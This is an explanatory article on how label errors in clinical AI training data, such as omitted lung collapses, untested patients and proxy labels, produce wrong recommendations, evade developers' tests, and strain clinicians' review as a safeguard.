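# Human review as a safeguard against clinical AI errors that come from flawed training data

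## What is human review of clinical AI meant to protect against?

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that turns information about a patient, such as an X-ray or blood results, into something a clinician can use to decide what to do. Hospitals use it to look for disease on scans, estimate risks, suggest drug doses and draft documents. By 28 August 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, had cleared 1,247 AI-enabled devices, up from fewer than 700 in 2023, according to agency figures reported by Healthcare Brew (2025).

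Clinical AI systems sometimes make wrong recommendations. The usual safeguard is human review, also called human-in-the-loop oversight, in which a clinician checks the AI's recommendation and can reject it before it affects care. Review is meant only to stop a wrong recommendation from leading to wrong treatment, or to no treatment for someone who needed it. It does not make the AI's recommendations more accurate.

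Some wrong recommendations from clinical AI stem from errors in the records used to train the model. Suppose a hospital buys a model that reads chest X-rays. The developer trained it on old films and radiologists' reports on them, but some reports failed to mention a collapsed lung that was visible on the film. A man comes to the emergency department short of breath. He has a small pneumothorax, which means that air has leaked between his lung and chest wall and part of the lung has collapsed. The pneumothorax may get bigger, but the model tells the doctor that the X-ray is normal.

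### How a model learns from labelled examples

Training data are the records, images or text from which an AI model learns. In the X-ray case, each film comes with a label, such as "pneumonia", that the model learns to predict. Most image models in radiology are convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters over the image to pick up edges, shapes and textures (Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical AI in Radiology*). The model uses these patterns to compute a number between 0 and 1 for each disease. Training compares that number with the film's label and adjusts the model's internal settings to bring the number slightly closer to the label. It doesn't check the label against the patient's actual condition, so if a film shows a collapsed lung but is labelled "normal", the adjustment lowers the model's number for collapsed lung when it should raise it.

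Ideally, a person would mark each finding by hand on the image itself, according to *Performance and Agreement When Annotating Chest X-ray Text Reports*. That is slow, so developers often use software to extract labels from existing reports. *Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining on large-scale, unlabeled non-medical images* describes how this was done for ChestX-ray14, a large collection of chest X-rays. The software searched each report for fourteen chest diseases and attached the label "normal" if it found none or if the report called the chest normal. An X-ray showing a collapsed lung would therefore be labeled "normal" if its report omitted the collapse and mentioned nothing else on the list.

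Better labelling software would not help much, because the main problem is that reports can differ from what the films show. For *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset*, two radiologists reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen reports, and the software's labels for pneumothorax matched theirs perfectly. But even software that accurate will reproduce a report's omissions. In a check of 200 cases for *Deep transfer learning to quantify pleural effusion severity in chest X-rays*, labels from an automatic search of the reports differed from a radiologist's reading of those reports in 6.5% of cases, and from what a doctor marked on the films in 11%. Most of the disagreement with the doctor was over whether the amount of fluid around the lung was small or moderate, not over missed disease. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* found higher rates of disagreement between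 software reading the films and the written reports, at 20.1% of 19,637 cases at one institution and 24.6% of 5,467 at another. In any given case, though, either the software or the report could have been wrong.

Label errors can be random or systematic. A random error is unrelated to the features of the case, as when a clerk attaches a report to the wrong film. A systematic error recurs for a kind of case or patient, so the model learns it as a pattern. For example, if radiologists routinely left small lung collapses out of their reports because most heal without treatment, those films would carry the label "normal", and the model would learn to classify small collapses as normal.

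A label can also be accurate but record the wrong thing. A proxy label is a measurable substitute for what the developer wants to predict, such as the cost of care used in place of the need for care. Report wording is arguably a proxy too, since the developer wants to know what is in the chest but uses what someone wrote about it. The reference standard, meaning the answers that count as correct when researchers score a model or a clinician, can have the same gaps.

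### How the output reaches a clinician

For the man in the emergency department, the model's raw output might be 0.08 for pneumothorax. If every disease scores below the threshold the developer has set, say 0.5, the screen shows "normal" and the doctor never sees the 0.08.

Other systems deliver their output differently. A risk model puts a percentage next to a patient's name, or sets off an alert when the percentage rises. A detection model draws a box around a suspicious spot on a scan. A dosing tool proposes an insulin dose. A large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text that writes answers in ordinary language, can produce a paragraph of advice with many separate claims to check. In the protocol for *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, the treating physician checks each AI-written discharge document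 for seven types of error, including wrong dosages, missing warnings and content that the source documents do not support.

Omissions are hard to check because the report contains no wrong statement to disagree with. *CXR-LLaVA*, which presents a model that writes chest X-ray reports, includes a real X-ray much like the invented one. The model correctly described fluid around the left lung but left out both a pneumothorax on the same side and the drainage tube. The example doesn't show why the model missed them, so it should not count as a known training-data error.

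### The clinician as a barrier

In safety engineering, a barrier is a safeguard between a hazard and the harm it could cause. Alarms, automatic shutdowns and people can all be barriers. In the best-known description of how barriers fail, the psychologist Reason (*Human error*, 2000) compared them to slices of Swiss cheese with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. Harm usually occurs only when holes in several slices line up.

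Some holes come from what Reason called active failures, the slips and mistakes of people in direct contact with the patient. Others come from latent conditions, weaknesses that designers and managers build into a system and that may lie dormant for years. Reason wrote about hospitals and nuclear plants, well before today's clinical AI, but a gap in the training data closely fits his description of a latent condition. Someone far from the bedside introduced it long ago, and it does no damage until the system is used on the kind of patient the data left out. Reason also observed that people can find and repair latent conditions before an accident, whereas the specific form an active failure will take is hard to foresee.

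*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* criticizes the Swiss cheese model for leaving out feedback. If an emergency doctor corrects the AI, for example, the Swiss cheese model includes no way for that correction to reach the developer.

Engineers in the chemical industry have stricter rules about when a person counts as a safety barrier. Under *Approach for evaluating human safety barriers* (2009), a method from INERIS, the French institute for industrial risk, the barrier must work faster than the accident unfolds and be independent of whatever caused it. If an operator falls ill and lets a tank overflow, the analyst cannot count on that same operator to stop the overflow.

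Independence is the harder condition for clinical review to meet. The doctor may struggle to see small collapses for much the same reasons that the old radiologists left them out. If the AI and a clinician judging alone would both get a case wrong, that is a shared error, and review has little chance of stopping it. A doctor who would have read the film correctly alone may also look less carefully after seeing the word "normal". This is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking. *The EU AI Act* notes in its guidance for healthcare facilities that this can happen even when the advice contradicts other evidence or the clinician's own judgement.

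### Four steps, any of which can fail

To save the man with the collapsed lung, the doctor has to get through four steps.

1. Notice the output. A red box on an image attracts attention. A "normal" in a column of other results may not.
2. Doubt it. Something has to count against the result, and here it is the sudden breathlessness, which a normal film does not explain.
3. Find the right answer. The doctor opens the film and has to spot the faint line where the edge of the lung has come away from the ribs, or else find a colleague who can.
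4. Act on it. The doctor overrides the result, keeps the man in hospital and arranges treatment.

Failure at any step lets the error through. INERIS divides the process more coarsely, into detection, diagnosis and action. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. In medicine, it is worth separating doubt from finding the right answer, because a doctor can be fairly sure that a result is wrong without knowing what is right. The last step also matters, because badly designed oversight, Gaube and colleagues warn, gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, which creates an illusion of control.

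The steps multiply. If q₁ is the chance of noticing the output, q₂ the chance of doubting it once noticed, and so on, then

chance of catching the error = q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄.

Even a careful doctor who succeeds nine times in ten at each of four steps catches only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of errors.

### The arithmetic of review

The share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer lets through is the miss rate. With it, the basic sum is short:

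errors reaching care = recommendations × error rate × miss rate.

If the model makes 1,000 recommendations, 5% of them are wrong, and reviewers miss half of the wrong ones, then 25 errors reach patients (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.5). These numbers are illustrative, and measured miss rates vary considerably with the task. Halving either the error rate or the miss rate would reduce the total to 12.5, provided the other rate stays the same.

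The share of errors that reviewers miss is a better measure of this safeguard than the share of recommendations that are wrong after review. Twenty-five errors in 1,000 recommendations is only 2.5%, but the reviewers in this example missed half of the errors. The INERIS method would give them no credit. It divides the risk by 100 for a human barrier that fails less than 1% of the times it is needed, by 10 for one that fails 1% to 10% of the time, and by 1 for one that fails 10% or more of the time. A 50% miss rate is far above that last threshold. The rule is deliberately cautious and was designed for major industrial accidents, so it doesn't show that halving clinical errors is worthless.

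The sum also leaves out the 950 correct recommendations out of 1,000, which a reviewer can wrongly reject. If the doctor rejects 4% of them, 38 good recommendations are lost, against 25 bad ones stopped. The break-even point is 25 ÷ 950, or about 2.6%. A reviewer who rejected everything would miss no errors but would be useless, because all 950 correct recommendations would be lost. This count treats every mistake as equally bad, although a needless second look at a healthy chest takes some minutes and dismissing a correct warning of a collapsed lung could kill the patient. Still, rejection always has some downside. Gaube and colleagues list the effort, the delay and the harm that a mistaken intervention can do. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* describes both automation bias and its opposite, algorithmic aversion, which is the undue rejection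 of AI advice.

### Checking before care and monitoring afterwards

Suppose the emergency doctor accepts the "normal" result and sends the man home, and a radiologist sees the collapse on the film the next morning. The hospital may be able to call him back, but the radiologist's reading was not human review in the sense used above, because it came after the recommendation had affected care.

Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output before harm occurs, from systemic oversight, in which people watch results across many cases and then retrain or redesign the system. The phrase "human-on-the-loop" adds some confusion. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026) uses it for systems that run without waiting for the person who watches them and may step in, whereas a human-in-the-loop system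 cannot proceed without a person.

Monitoring afterwards comes too late to help a patient who has already gone home, but it can reveal that the model repeatedly classifies small lung collapses as normal, a pattern that a doctor looking at one X-ray cannot see. The same radiologist can both override a single result and report the pattern.

### The same word on the screen, from different causes

Flawed training data are only one possible cause of a wrong "normal" result. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* lists incorrect training data alongside poor image quality, models that generalise badly and users who misread the output. The main possible causes in the case of the man with the collapsed lung are below.

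| Cause | What went wrong | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The old reports left out collapses like this one | Correct the labels and retrain the model |
| Bad input | The film is blurred, or cuts off the top of the lung | Take another film |
| Software fault | The screen shows the result for a different patient | Repair the software |
| Changed conditions | A new X-ray machine makes images unlike the training films | Test the model on the new images, then adjust or retrain it |

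Changed conditions are easy to confuse with flawed training data because both result in a model that does not suit its patients, but when conditions change, every label may have been correct when the developer collected it. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* uses the term data drift for this mismatch, which can arise over time or when a hospital uses the model in a setting unlike the one it came from. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, divide it into covariate shift, where the mix of patients changes, and concept drift, where the link between patients' characteristics and what the model predicts changes.

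The emergency doctor sees the word "normal" in all four cases and usually can't tell them apart. The cause hardly matters for tonight's patient, because the remedy is to reject the result in every case, but it matters for the next patient. A new film fixes a blurred image, but a model that learned to label small collapses as normal will give the same answer again.

People with more time than an emergency doctor often cannot find the cause either. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) covers 429 safety reports about devices that use AI. The reviewers judged 108 to be potentially related to the AI, and another 148 had too little information to decide. Babic and colleagues had the same problem with 943 such reports. None gave the location of the event, and even when a device had clearly misidentified a microbe, the researchers struggled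 to establish whether its AI was responsible.

Closer study can reveal more about a tool's errors, but clinicians can't do that kind of analysis between patients on a night shift. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* categorizes a tool's failures across 300 patient charts. In 28 charts the expert reviewers had disagreed, so some of the apparent errors may have been uncertain labels. In 22 the tool had failed to extract information properly from the record, and in 6 it had produced a false drug dose.

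Because real errors are so hard to trace, researchers who want to know whether clinicians will reject bad advice usually write the bad advice themselves. They then know which answer is wrong and can count the clinicians who accept it. But these planted errors don't come from training data, so they may be easier or harder to spot than errors a model learned from incomplete reports.

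## How does an error in the training data become a wrong recommendation?

A model trained on wrong labels learns roughly how often each kind of case carried each label, rather than storing the labels individually. If 56 in every 100 X-rays with a certain faint line near the ribs were labeled "collapsed lung", a well-trained model will give the next such X-ray a score of about 0.56. One wrong label among thousands hardly changes that score, but many wrong labels can, and the damage depends heavily on which cases are mislabeled.

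### Random and systematic label errors

If 1,000 training films look alike to the model and 650 of the patients really had a collapsed lung, the true probability, p, of a collapsed lung for such a film is 0.65. With correct labels, the model would learn this value and, at a cut-off of 0.5, would flag the next patient whose film looks the same.

Now suppose that a faulty file transfer flips 30% of all the labels, whatever the films show. Of the 650 collapsed lungs, 455 keep the right label. Of the 350 healthy lungs, 105 gain the label "collapsed lung" by mistake. That makes 560 films with the label, so the model learns 0.56. In general, if a share h of all labels flips at random,

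learned probability = (1 − h)p + h(1 − p) = h + (1 − 2h)p.

The model still flags the case, and would for any h below one half, because the formula leaves a true probability of 0.5 unchanged and keeps higher probabilities above 0.5. But the flips narrow the range of scores. With h = 0.3, a patient who certainly has no collapse scores 0.3, and a patient who certainly has one scores 0.7. A hospital that set its cut-off at 0.2 because the condition is dangerous would get an alert for every patient, while a cut-off of 0.8 would produce no alerts at all.

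Omissions work differently. Suppose the file transfer is fine, but radiologists left the collapse out of 30% of the reports on patients who had one. Then 195 of the 650 films carry the label "normal" and no healthy film gains a false label. The model learns 455 out of 1,000, or 0.455, and misses the case. If a share r of true cases goes into the record as healthy,

learned probability = (1 − r)p.

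Only the omissions changed the recommendation, although they produced fewer wrong labels (195) than the random flips (300). Both left 455 collapsed lungs correctly labelled, but the flips also added 105 false positives, which happened to make up for much of the loss. Omissions add no false positives. With r = 0.3, the model flags a film only if its true probability of collapse is at least 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.71. If radiologists leave out more than half of the collapses, no film reaches the cut-off, even when the collapse is obvious.

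In practice r will vary with the kind of case. If radiologists omit 60% of small collapses and 5% of large ones, a true probability of 0.65 becomes 0.26 for films that suggest a small collapse and about 0.62 for films that suggest a large one. The model then works well on large collapses but classifies small ones as normal.

Some systematic errors are disagreements about definitions. In *GreenRFM* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026), Chinese radiologists reread CT scans that a public dataset had labelled positive for hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. By their own reporting practice, they considered only 33.9% to show a hernia worth reporting. A label that is correct by the standards of the hospital where it originated can therefore be wrong at a hospital that buys the model.

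Both formulas assume that the model sees many examples of each kind of case and doesn't memorise individual labels. The second assumption can fail. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, trained an ordinary model on images of bowel cancer tissue after randomly corrupting the labels at a rate of 50%. The model classified 93.8% of the test images correctly at its best point in training, but by the last rounds it had begun to fit the wrong labels and its accuracy had fallen to 52.3%.

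### Patients nobody tested

Many labels come from test results, and a patient without a test has no result. Developers often fill the gap with "negative". Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, write this as a product:

recorded label = true condition × tested,

where each term is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A patient who has the disease but never had the test gets 1 × 0 = 0, the same label as a healthy patient. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a common example. Many sepsis models define the condition by laboratory results, so an untested patient counts as free of sepsis by definition. Developers have a reason for this, as Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, explain: a model trained only on tested patients may be valid only for the small fraction of patients who get tested.

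If testing is accurate, r in the second formula is the share of true cases that nobody tested. A value of 0.3 is plausible. *Unveiling the hidden burden* cites estimates that about 30% of cases of high blood pressure and diabetes in England go undetected, as do 36% of cases of depression. The share missing from a particular hospital's training data could be higher or lower. A diagnosis can also be missing when the patient was tested. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) points out that clinicians sometimes see a borderline result and judge that it doesn't need a diagnosis. A model trained on recorded diagnoses learns from the missing diagnosis whether or not the patient was tested.

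The consequences are more troubling when the gap affects only one group of patients. Suppose clinicians test everyone in group A who has the disease but miss 30% of those in group B. A patient from each group has a true probability of 0.65 of having the disease. The model gives the group A patient a score of 0.65 and flags the case, but it gives the group B patient 0.455 and doesn't flag it. It also ranks the group B patient below a group A patient whose true probability is only 0.5, which matters when a clinic works down a list from the highest score.

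This happens only if the model can tell the groups apart. Deleting the race or sex field may not prevent that, because other entries in the record can be closely related to it. If the model can't distinguish the groups, it learns a blend of the two. With groups of equal size, the blend is 0.85 × 0.65, or about 0.55, and the model flags both patients.

Chang and colleagues proved a more general version of this. If two groups have the same mix of characteristics, and the same risk for any given characteristics, testing one group less creates no gap between them in how well the model ranks patients. They call this an idealised case. When the groups differed, undertesting could create a gap, though under some assumptions it did not if the undertested group had the lower risk. They also describe a feedback loop in which a low score discourages a clinician from ordering a test, the patient's disease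 stays unrecorded, and the next version of the model is trained on records with even fewer positive labels for similar patients.

In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) compared testing in emergency visits by Black and White patients, matched on age, sex, main complaint and urgency, at two US teaching hospitals. In the Boston hospital, 63.0% of White patients had a blood count, against 61.3% of Black patients, and 10.3% against 9.5% had a blood culture, which looks for bacteria in the blood. Black patients more often had a troponin test, which detects heart damage (19.3% against 17.2%). The Michigan hospital showed similar patterns.

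These differences are small. If the missing blood cultures would have found infections at the same rate as the others, the records of Black patients would contain about 8% fewer infections than they should, which would turn a true probability of 0.65 into about 0.60. That would change the recommendation only for patients close to the cut-off. The researchers did not train a model on the data and could not tell which patients should have been tested. *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions* also reports less testing among Black patients sent home from US emergency departments, but no difference between Black and White patients admitted to hospital. How much this problem affects a model may therefore depend on which part of the hospital supplied its data.

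### Labels that stand for something else

A model trained on a proxy label, such as the cost of care in place of the need for it, can learn its task perfectly and still give bad advice. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a different label helped. Radiologists normally grade knee X-rays by the damage they can see. When researchers instead trained a model to predict the pain that patients reported, its severity scores accounted for far more of the racial disparity in pain than the radiologists' grades did. A model trained on those grades would have learned them accurately but missed something in the X-rays that was related to pain.

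Depression has no blood test or scan, so developers have to decide whose account to use as the label, and most choose the clinician's. According to *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?* (Tonge and Adams, 2026), only one of 19 earlier studies predicting or diagnosing depression from health records used patients' own reports.

Tonge and Adams tested how the choice of label affects a model, using the records of 644,387 US adults. They trained a decision tree, a simple kind of model, on each of three labels. The first was a clinician's diagnosis code for depression. The second was a score of 26 or 27 out of 27 on the PHQ-9, a form on which patients rate nine symptoms. The third required both.

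Only 44.5% of the patients with those extreme scores had a clinician's code for depression. If the form is right about these patients, r is 0.555, and the model would learn a score of only 0.40 even for a patient whose true probability of depression is 0.9.

The three trees performed about equally poorly, with an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.62 and 0.64. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the label above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the trees relied on different information. The five most influential features for predicting clinicians' codes were an anxiety diagnosis, being recorded as White, being unmarried, smoking and being female. For predicting patients' reports, they were younger age, an anxiety diagnosis, being unmarried and two blood pressure readings.

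Race would become influential in this way if clinicians recorded depression more readily in White patients. Tonge and Adams cite earlier research in which Black patients were less likely to have a mental health problem diagnosed, but their own data can't establish that this is the cause. Patients' scores have errors too, since physical illness can cause the tiredness and poor sleep that the form counts as symptoms of depression. Each tree's AUC measures how well it predicted its own label, so the similar AUCs don't mean that the three trees were equally accurate at identifying who was depressed.

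### Missing groups and incidental cues

Training data can also cause errors when every label is correct, for example when it includes very few patients from a particular group. Training adjusts the model to reduce its total error, so if a group supplies 2% of the examples, the model can do very well overall while being badly wrong about that group. It applies to those patients what it learned from everyone else.

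Polygenic risk scores estimate a person's risk of a disease by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Adebamowo and colleagues cite an analysis in which scores derived from people of European ancestry were on average several times more accurate for that group than for people of African ancestry. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to genetic distance from the people in the original data. Software that works as designed could therefore place a woman of African ancestry in the wrong risk group for breast cancer.

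The other way is through incidental cues, which accompany a disease in the training data but aren't part of it. Doctors often treat a large collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air escape. Films taken afterwards show the tube, and they are correctly labelled "collapsed lung" while some air remains. The tube is also much easier to see than the edge of the lung. A model can match many of its labels by giving high scores to films with tubes. Nobody has yet treated the man from the emergency department, so his film shows no tube and the model gives it a low score.

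*The Label Is Not the Disease* mentions a sepsis model with a similar weakness. The model performed much worse when researchers evaluated it on data from before treatment began, so part of its accuracy had come from signs that clinicians had already recognised the sepsis. A model like this performs worst before treatment, when a warning would be most useful.

### Experiments with wrong labels

The two formulas suggest that systematic errors should do more harm than random ones. Researchers can check this by deliberately corrupting the labels, so they know the damage comes from the training data.

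Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, compared systematic and random labelling errors at the same error rate. To produce systematic errors, they labelled images with BiomedCLIP, an AI model that matches medical images with text and tends to make the same mistake on images that look alike. To produce random errors, they flipped correct labels at BiomedCLIP's error rate. They then trained new models on each set of images, mixed with between 10 and 1,000 correctly labelled images (at least 50 for the X-rays). The AUC ranges below cover these mixtures.

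| Images | Share of wrong labels | AUC with systematic errors | AUC with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, cancer or not | 27.2% | 0.841–0.854 | 0.938–0.958 |
| Skin lesions, eight types | 20.5% | 0.592–0.738 | 0.782–0.813 |
| Chest X-rays, fifteen labels | 28.3% | 0.619–0.627 | 0.575–0.600 |

The systematic errors were clearly worse on the tissue slides and skin lesions, but the result reversed on the chest X-rays. The skin comparison makes the systematic errors look slightly worse than they were, because BiomedCLIP sorted the lesions only into malignant and benign, while the new models had to tell eight types apart.

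The reason is that most findings on a chest X-ray are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 films show a particular finding. Flipping 28.3% of the labels leaves about 143 of the 200 labelled correctly and puts a false positive label on about 2,773 of the other 9,800, so about 95% of the positive labels are false. On the tissue slides, where half of the images contained cancer, flipping 27.2% of the labels still left 73% of the positive labels correct. A model with unlimited X-rays could still find the faint signal, since the first formula keeps cases in the right order. But these models had only 5,000 films with wrong labels and at most 1,000 with correct ones.

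BiomedCLIP's errors on the X-rays still carried some useful information about disease. Xu and colleagues had it classify each film only as normal or abnormal, then applied that answer to all fifteen labels. This was crude, but an abnormal film is more likely than a normal one to show any given disease. With 100 correct labels in the mixture, the AUC for consolidation, where fluid or pus fills part of the lung, was 0.752 with BiomedCLIP's labels and 0.534 with random flips. The method failed for the label "No Finding", because an abnormal film should not get that label. Models trained mostly on BiomedCLIP's labels had an AUC of 0.284 for "No Finding", far worse than guessing.

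Li and colleagues saw something similar with labels that an LLM had extracted from CT reports. With the original labels, their model reached an AUC of 0.856. Treating every uncertain finding as absent, a systematic change, lowered it only to 0.828, while flipping 40% of all labels at random lowered it to 0.529. The two changes did not affect the same number of labels, so this is not a fair comparison of systematic and random errors. The team also flipped every label (h = 1), which provides a check on the first formula. The model should then learn 1 − p and rank all patients in reverse order, for an AUC of 1 − 0.856, or 0.144. The measured AUC was 0.135.

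Systematic errors also do more harm than random ones when a model has to draw outlines. *Detecting and Refurbishing Ground Truth Errors During Training* (Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues, 2026) used 500 heart ultrasound images on which people had outlined two chambers and the heart muscle. Such outlines help doctors calculate how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. To create errors, the team left outlines incomplete, moved their edges or merged two structures into one. These errors were either random, so that they could affect any structure, or systematic, so that the same fault recurred, such as every altered outline being too small.

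Random faults had surprisingly little effect. Systematic faults reduced the model's performance more, especially the shifted edges and the merged structures, although it still performed fairly well when outlines were always incomplete. Overall, its performance stayed reasonably good until more than half of the images had systematic faults. Islam and colleagues note that annotation errors usually affect less than 10% of the data, so their heavier tests were a worst case.

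Adding more data only partly solves the problem of flawed labels. When Xu and colleagues had just 10 correctly labelled tissue images, adding 50,000 labelled by BiomedCLIP raised the AUC from 0.579 to 0.846, because flawed labels were far better than almost none. When they had 5,000 correctly labelled images, the same addition lowered the AUC from 0.970 to 0.874. Using a bigger model didn't help. Six models, the largest with eleven times as many internal settings as the smallest, all had AUCs between 0.841 and 0.865 when BiomedCLIP's labels dominated, close to BiomedCLIP's own 0.84.

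### Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

Computer scientists have developed many training methods meant to cope with wrong labels. Ma and colleagues compared ten of them with ordinary training on seven sets of medical images. They corrupted the labels in four sets themselves, while the other three had wrong labels from real sources, such as community health workers' grades of eye disease and software that read X-ray reports.

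On the tissue images, when 20% of the labels were wrong, the kind of error made little difference to ordinary training. When 50% were wrong, ordinary training reached a best accuracy of 93.8% with random errors and 76.6% with errors that were plausible confusions for the particular image. Several of the special methods raised accuracy on the plausible errors above 90%.

The ten methods did much worse on errors that had arisen naturally. When each method was compared at its best point in training, none beat ordinary training on either set of eye photographs, and only one did on the chest X-rays, with 49.0% against 43.1%. The methods compared somewhat better at the end of training, when the ordinary model had had time to memorise wrong labels. The method that won on the X-rays then scored 56.0% on the smaller eye set, against 46.4% for ordinary training. Ma and colleagues also modified two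 of the methods and describe the gains as marginal.

Part of the trouble is that many methods for finding label errors assume a label is probably wrong if it is hard for the model to learn, and rare diseases are also hard to learn. On a set of skin images, one such method discarded every correctly labelled example of two rare conditions early in training, which in effect left both conditions out of the training data. The model then failed to recognise either condition in any test image.

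### What the reviewer sees

These experiments tested models but not the clinicians who might check their output. Still, the way each kind of error arises gives a fair idea of what those clinicians would see on the screen.

| Route | What a reviewer would probably see |
|---|---|
| Random label errors | Scattered mistakes with no common theme, and scores bunched towards the middle |
| Systematic label errors | The same wrong answer for the same kind of case, such as "normal" for every small collapse |
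| Untested patients recorded as healthy | Low risk scores for patients who resemble those whom clinicians seldom test |
| Proxy labels | A sound answer to a different question, such as a low score for a sick patient who has had little care |
| Groups missing from the data | An ordinary-looking score that may be too high or too low, with no sign that the model has seen few such patients |
| Incidental cues | Good results for patients already under treatment and poor ones for new arrivals |

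Scattered mistakes should be the easiest to doubt because some of them will be absurd. If the model reports a large lung collapse on an X-ray of two clearly healthy lungs, most doctors will notice the mistake when they open the image.

The other routes tend to produce plausible answers. "Normal" is a believable reading of a film with a faint, small collapse, and it is what many of the radiologists who supplied the training reports wrote. A low risk score also looks reasonable for a patient with few past diagnoses, even if there are few only because nobody ordered the tests. And a doctor who has watched the model flag large collapses correctly for months has little reason to distrust it on a small one.

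## Why can a flawed model pass its tests?

A developer's own tests often fail to expose a model that labels every small lung collapse "normal", because the test films come from the same archive as the training films. The developer sets aside a random share of the archive, perhaps a fifth, trains the model on the rest, and compares the model's answers on the held-back films with those films' labels. This exposes a model that has only memorised its training examples. But if radiologists left small collapses out of their reports, they did so throughout the archive, so held-back films that show small collapses are also labelled "normal", and the model's wrong answer counts as correct.

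Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, report that researchers often test chest X-ray models only against the automatic labels in the public dataset used to train them. In one report they reproduce, a radiologist found "no focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but the labelling software labelled the film "pneumonia". A model that had learned the same mistake would be scored as correct.

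### When the test repeats the error

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, but the records list 30 of those 100 as healthy. All 30 cases are of one recognisable kind, such as small collapses, and the model learns to reproduce the records exactly.

| Measure | Scored against the records | Scored against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cases found) | 70 of 70, or 100% | 70 of 100, or 70% |
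| Specificity (share of healthy patients correctly cleared) | 930 of 930, or 100% | 900 of 900, or 100% |

The developer would report a perfect model, and nobody could work out its true sensitivity from the records, because they contain no sign that the other 30 patients were ill.

A model that found all 100 cases would score worse on this test. Thirty of those cases would count as false alarms because the records don't list them as cases, so the model's measured specificity would drop to 900 out of 930, or 96.8%. A developer who chose between the two models by score would pick the one that misses 30 patients.

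Random omissions, by contrast, would make a good model look slightly worse than it is. If the 30 missing cases were scattered among the 100 with no pattern, a model that could recognise the disease clearly would still flag all 100, with scores of about 0.7. *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition* describes a mild case of this. The researchers rechecked 200 test cases for software that finds medical terms in Japanese case reports and corrected labels in 8. They concluded that their scores might be a little too low.

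Büttner, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Noisy Labels on Dental Deep Learning*, tested what happens when training and test labels contain the same errors. They introduced the errors themselves, so the damage is known to come from the training data. Dentists drew tight boxes around calculus (hardened plaque) on dental X-rays, and a model trained and tested on these boxes scored 0.77, where 1 is perfect. The team then doubled the area of every training box. The new model scored 0.24 on the accurate test boxes, but its score did not fall significantly when the test boxes were enlarged in the same way. This held even when the training and test boxes were both sixty times too large.

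The model was probably better at finding calculus than the drop to 0.24 suggests. A detection counted only if the overlap between the predicted box and the correct one was at least half of their combined area, so a box twice the correct size would barely count even if it contained the whole correct box. In the examples Büttner and colleagues show, the model still centred its boxes on the calculus.

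### When the average hides the error

Even when the test labels are accurate, a developer who looks only at the overall score can miss a model's failures in a small group of patients. Suppose 1,000 patients in a test have the disease and 40 of them belong to such a group. The model detects the disease in 912 of the other 960 (95%) but in only 10 of the 40 (25%). Its overall sensitivity is 92.2%, and it would still be 91.2% if the model missed all 40.

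A model can do well overall but badly on one group of patients, and that group may have nothing to do with age, sex or race. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) describes a model that did far worse on collapsed lungs without a chest drain than its overall result suggested. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives the AUC as 0.87 overall, 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without. Most of the X-rays of collapsed lungs showed a drain, so the overall result mostly reflected patients who had already been treated.

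An average accuracy score can also lead a hospital to choose the wrong product. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested five openly available models that accept both images and text on 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. MedGemma had the highest overall accuracy, at 69.8%, followed by Lingshu at 62.0%. But MedGemma found only 38% of the 432 collapsed lungs, while Lingshu found 67%. Two other models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, found none.

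Kale and Bajwa suspected that flawed labels might explain this, because software had extracted the labels from reports. They repeated the test on another collection, where radiologists had outlined each collapse on the film, and the same two models again found none of 432. The models' written answers were fluent and specific, and described the lungs as fully expanded. A version of Qwen2.5-VL ten times larger found only 4% of the collapses in the original set. Kale and Bajwa did not trace the failure to the training data.

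Separate results for each diagnosis and patient group would reveal failures like these, but only for groups that someone has recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that the usual breakdowns can't detect a failure tied to an image feature missing from the clinical record. Such breakdowns can also suggest the wrong cause. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), models' performance at detecting collapsed lungs differed significantly between men and women, but the difference was no longer significant once the same share of men and women in the test had chest drains.

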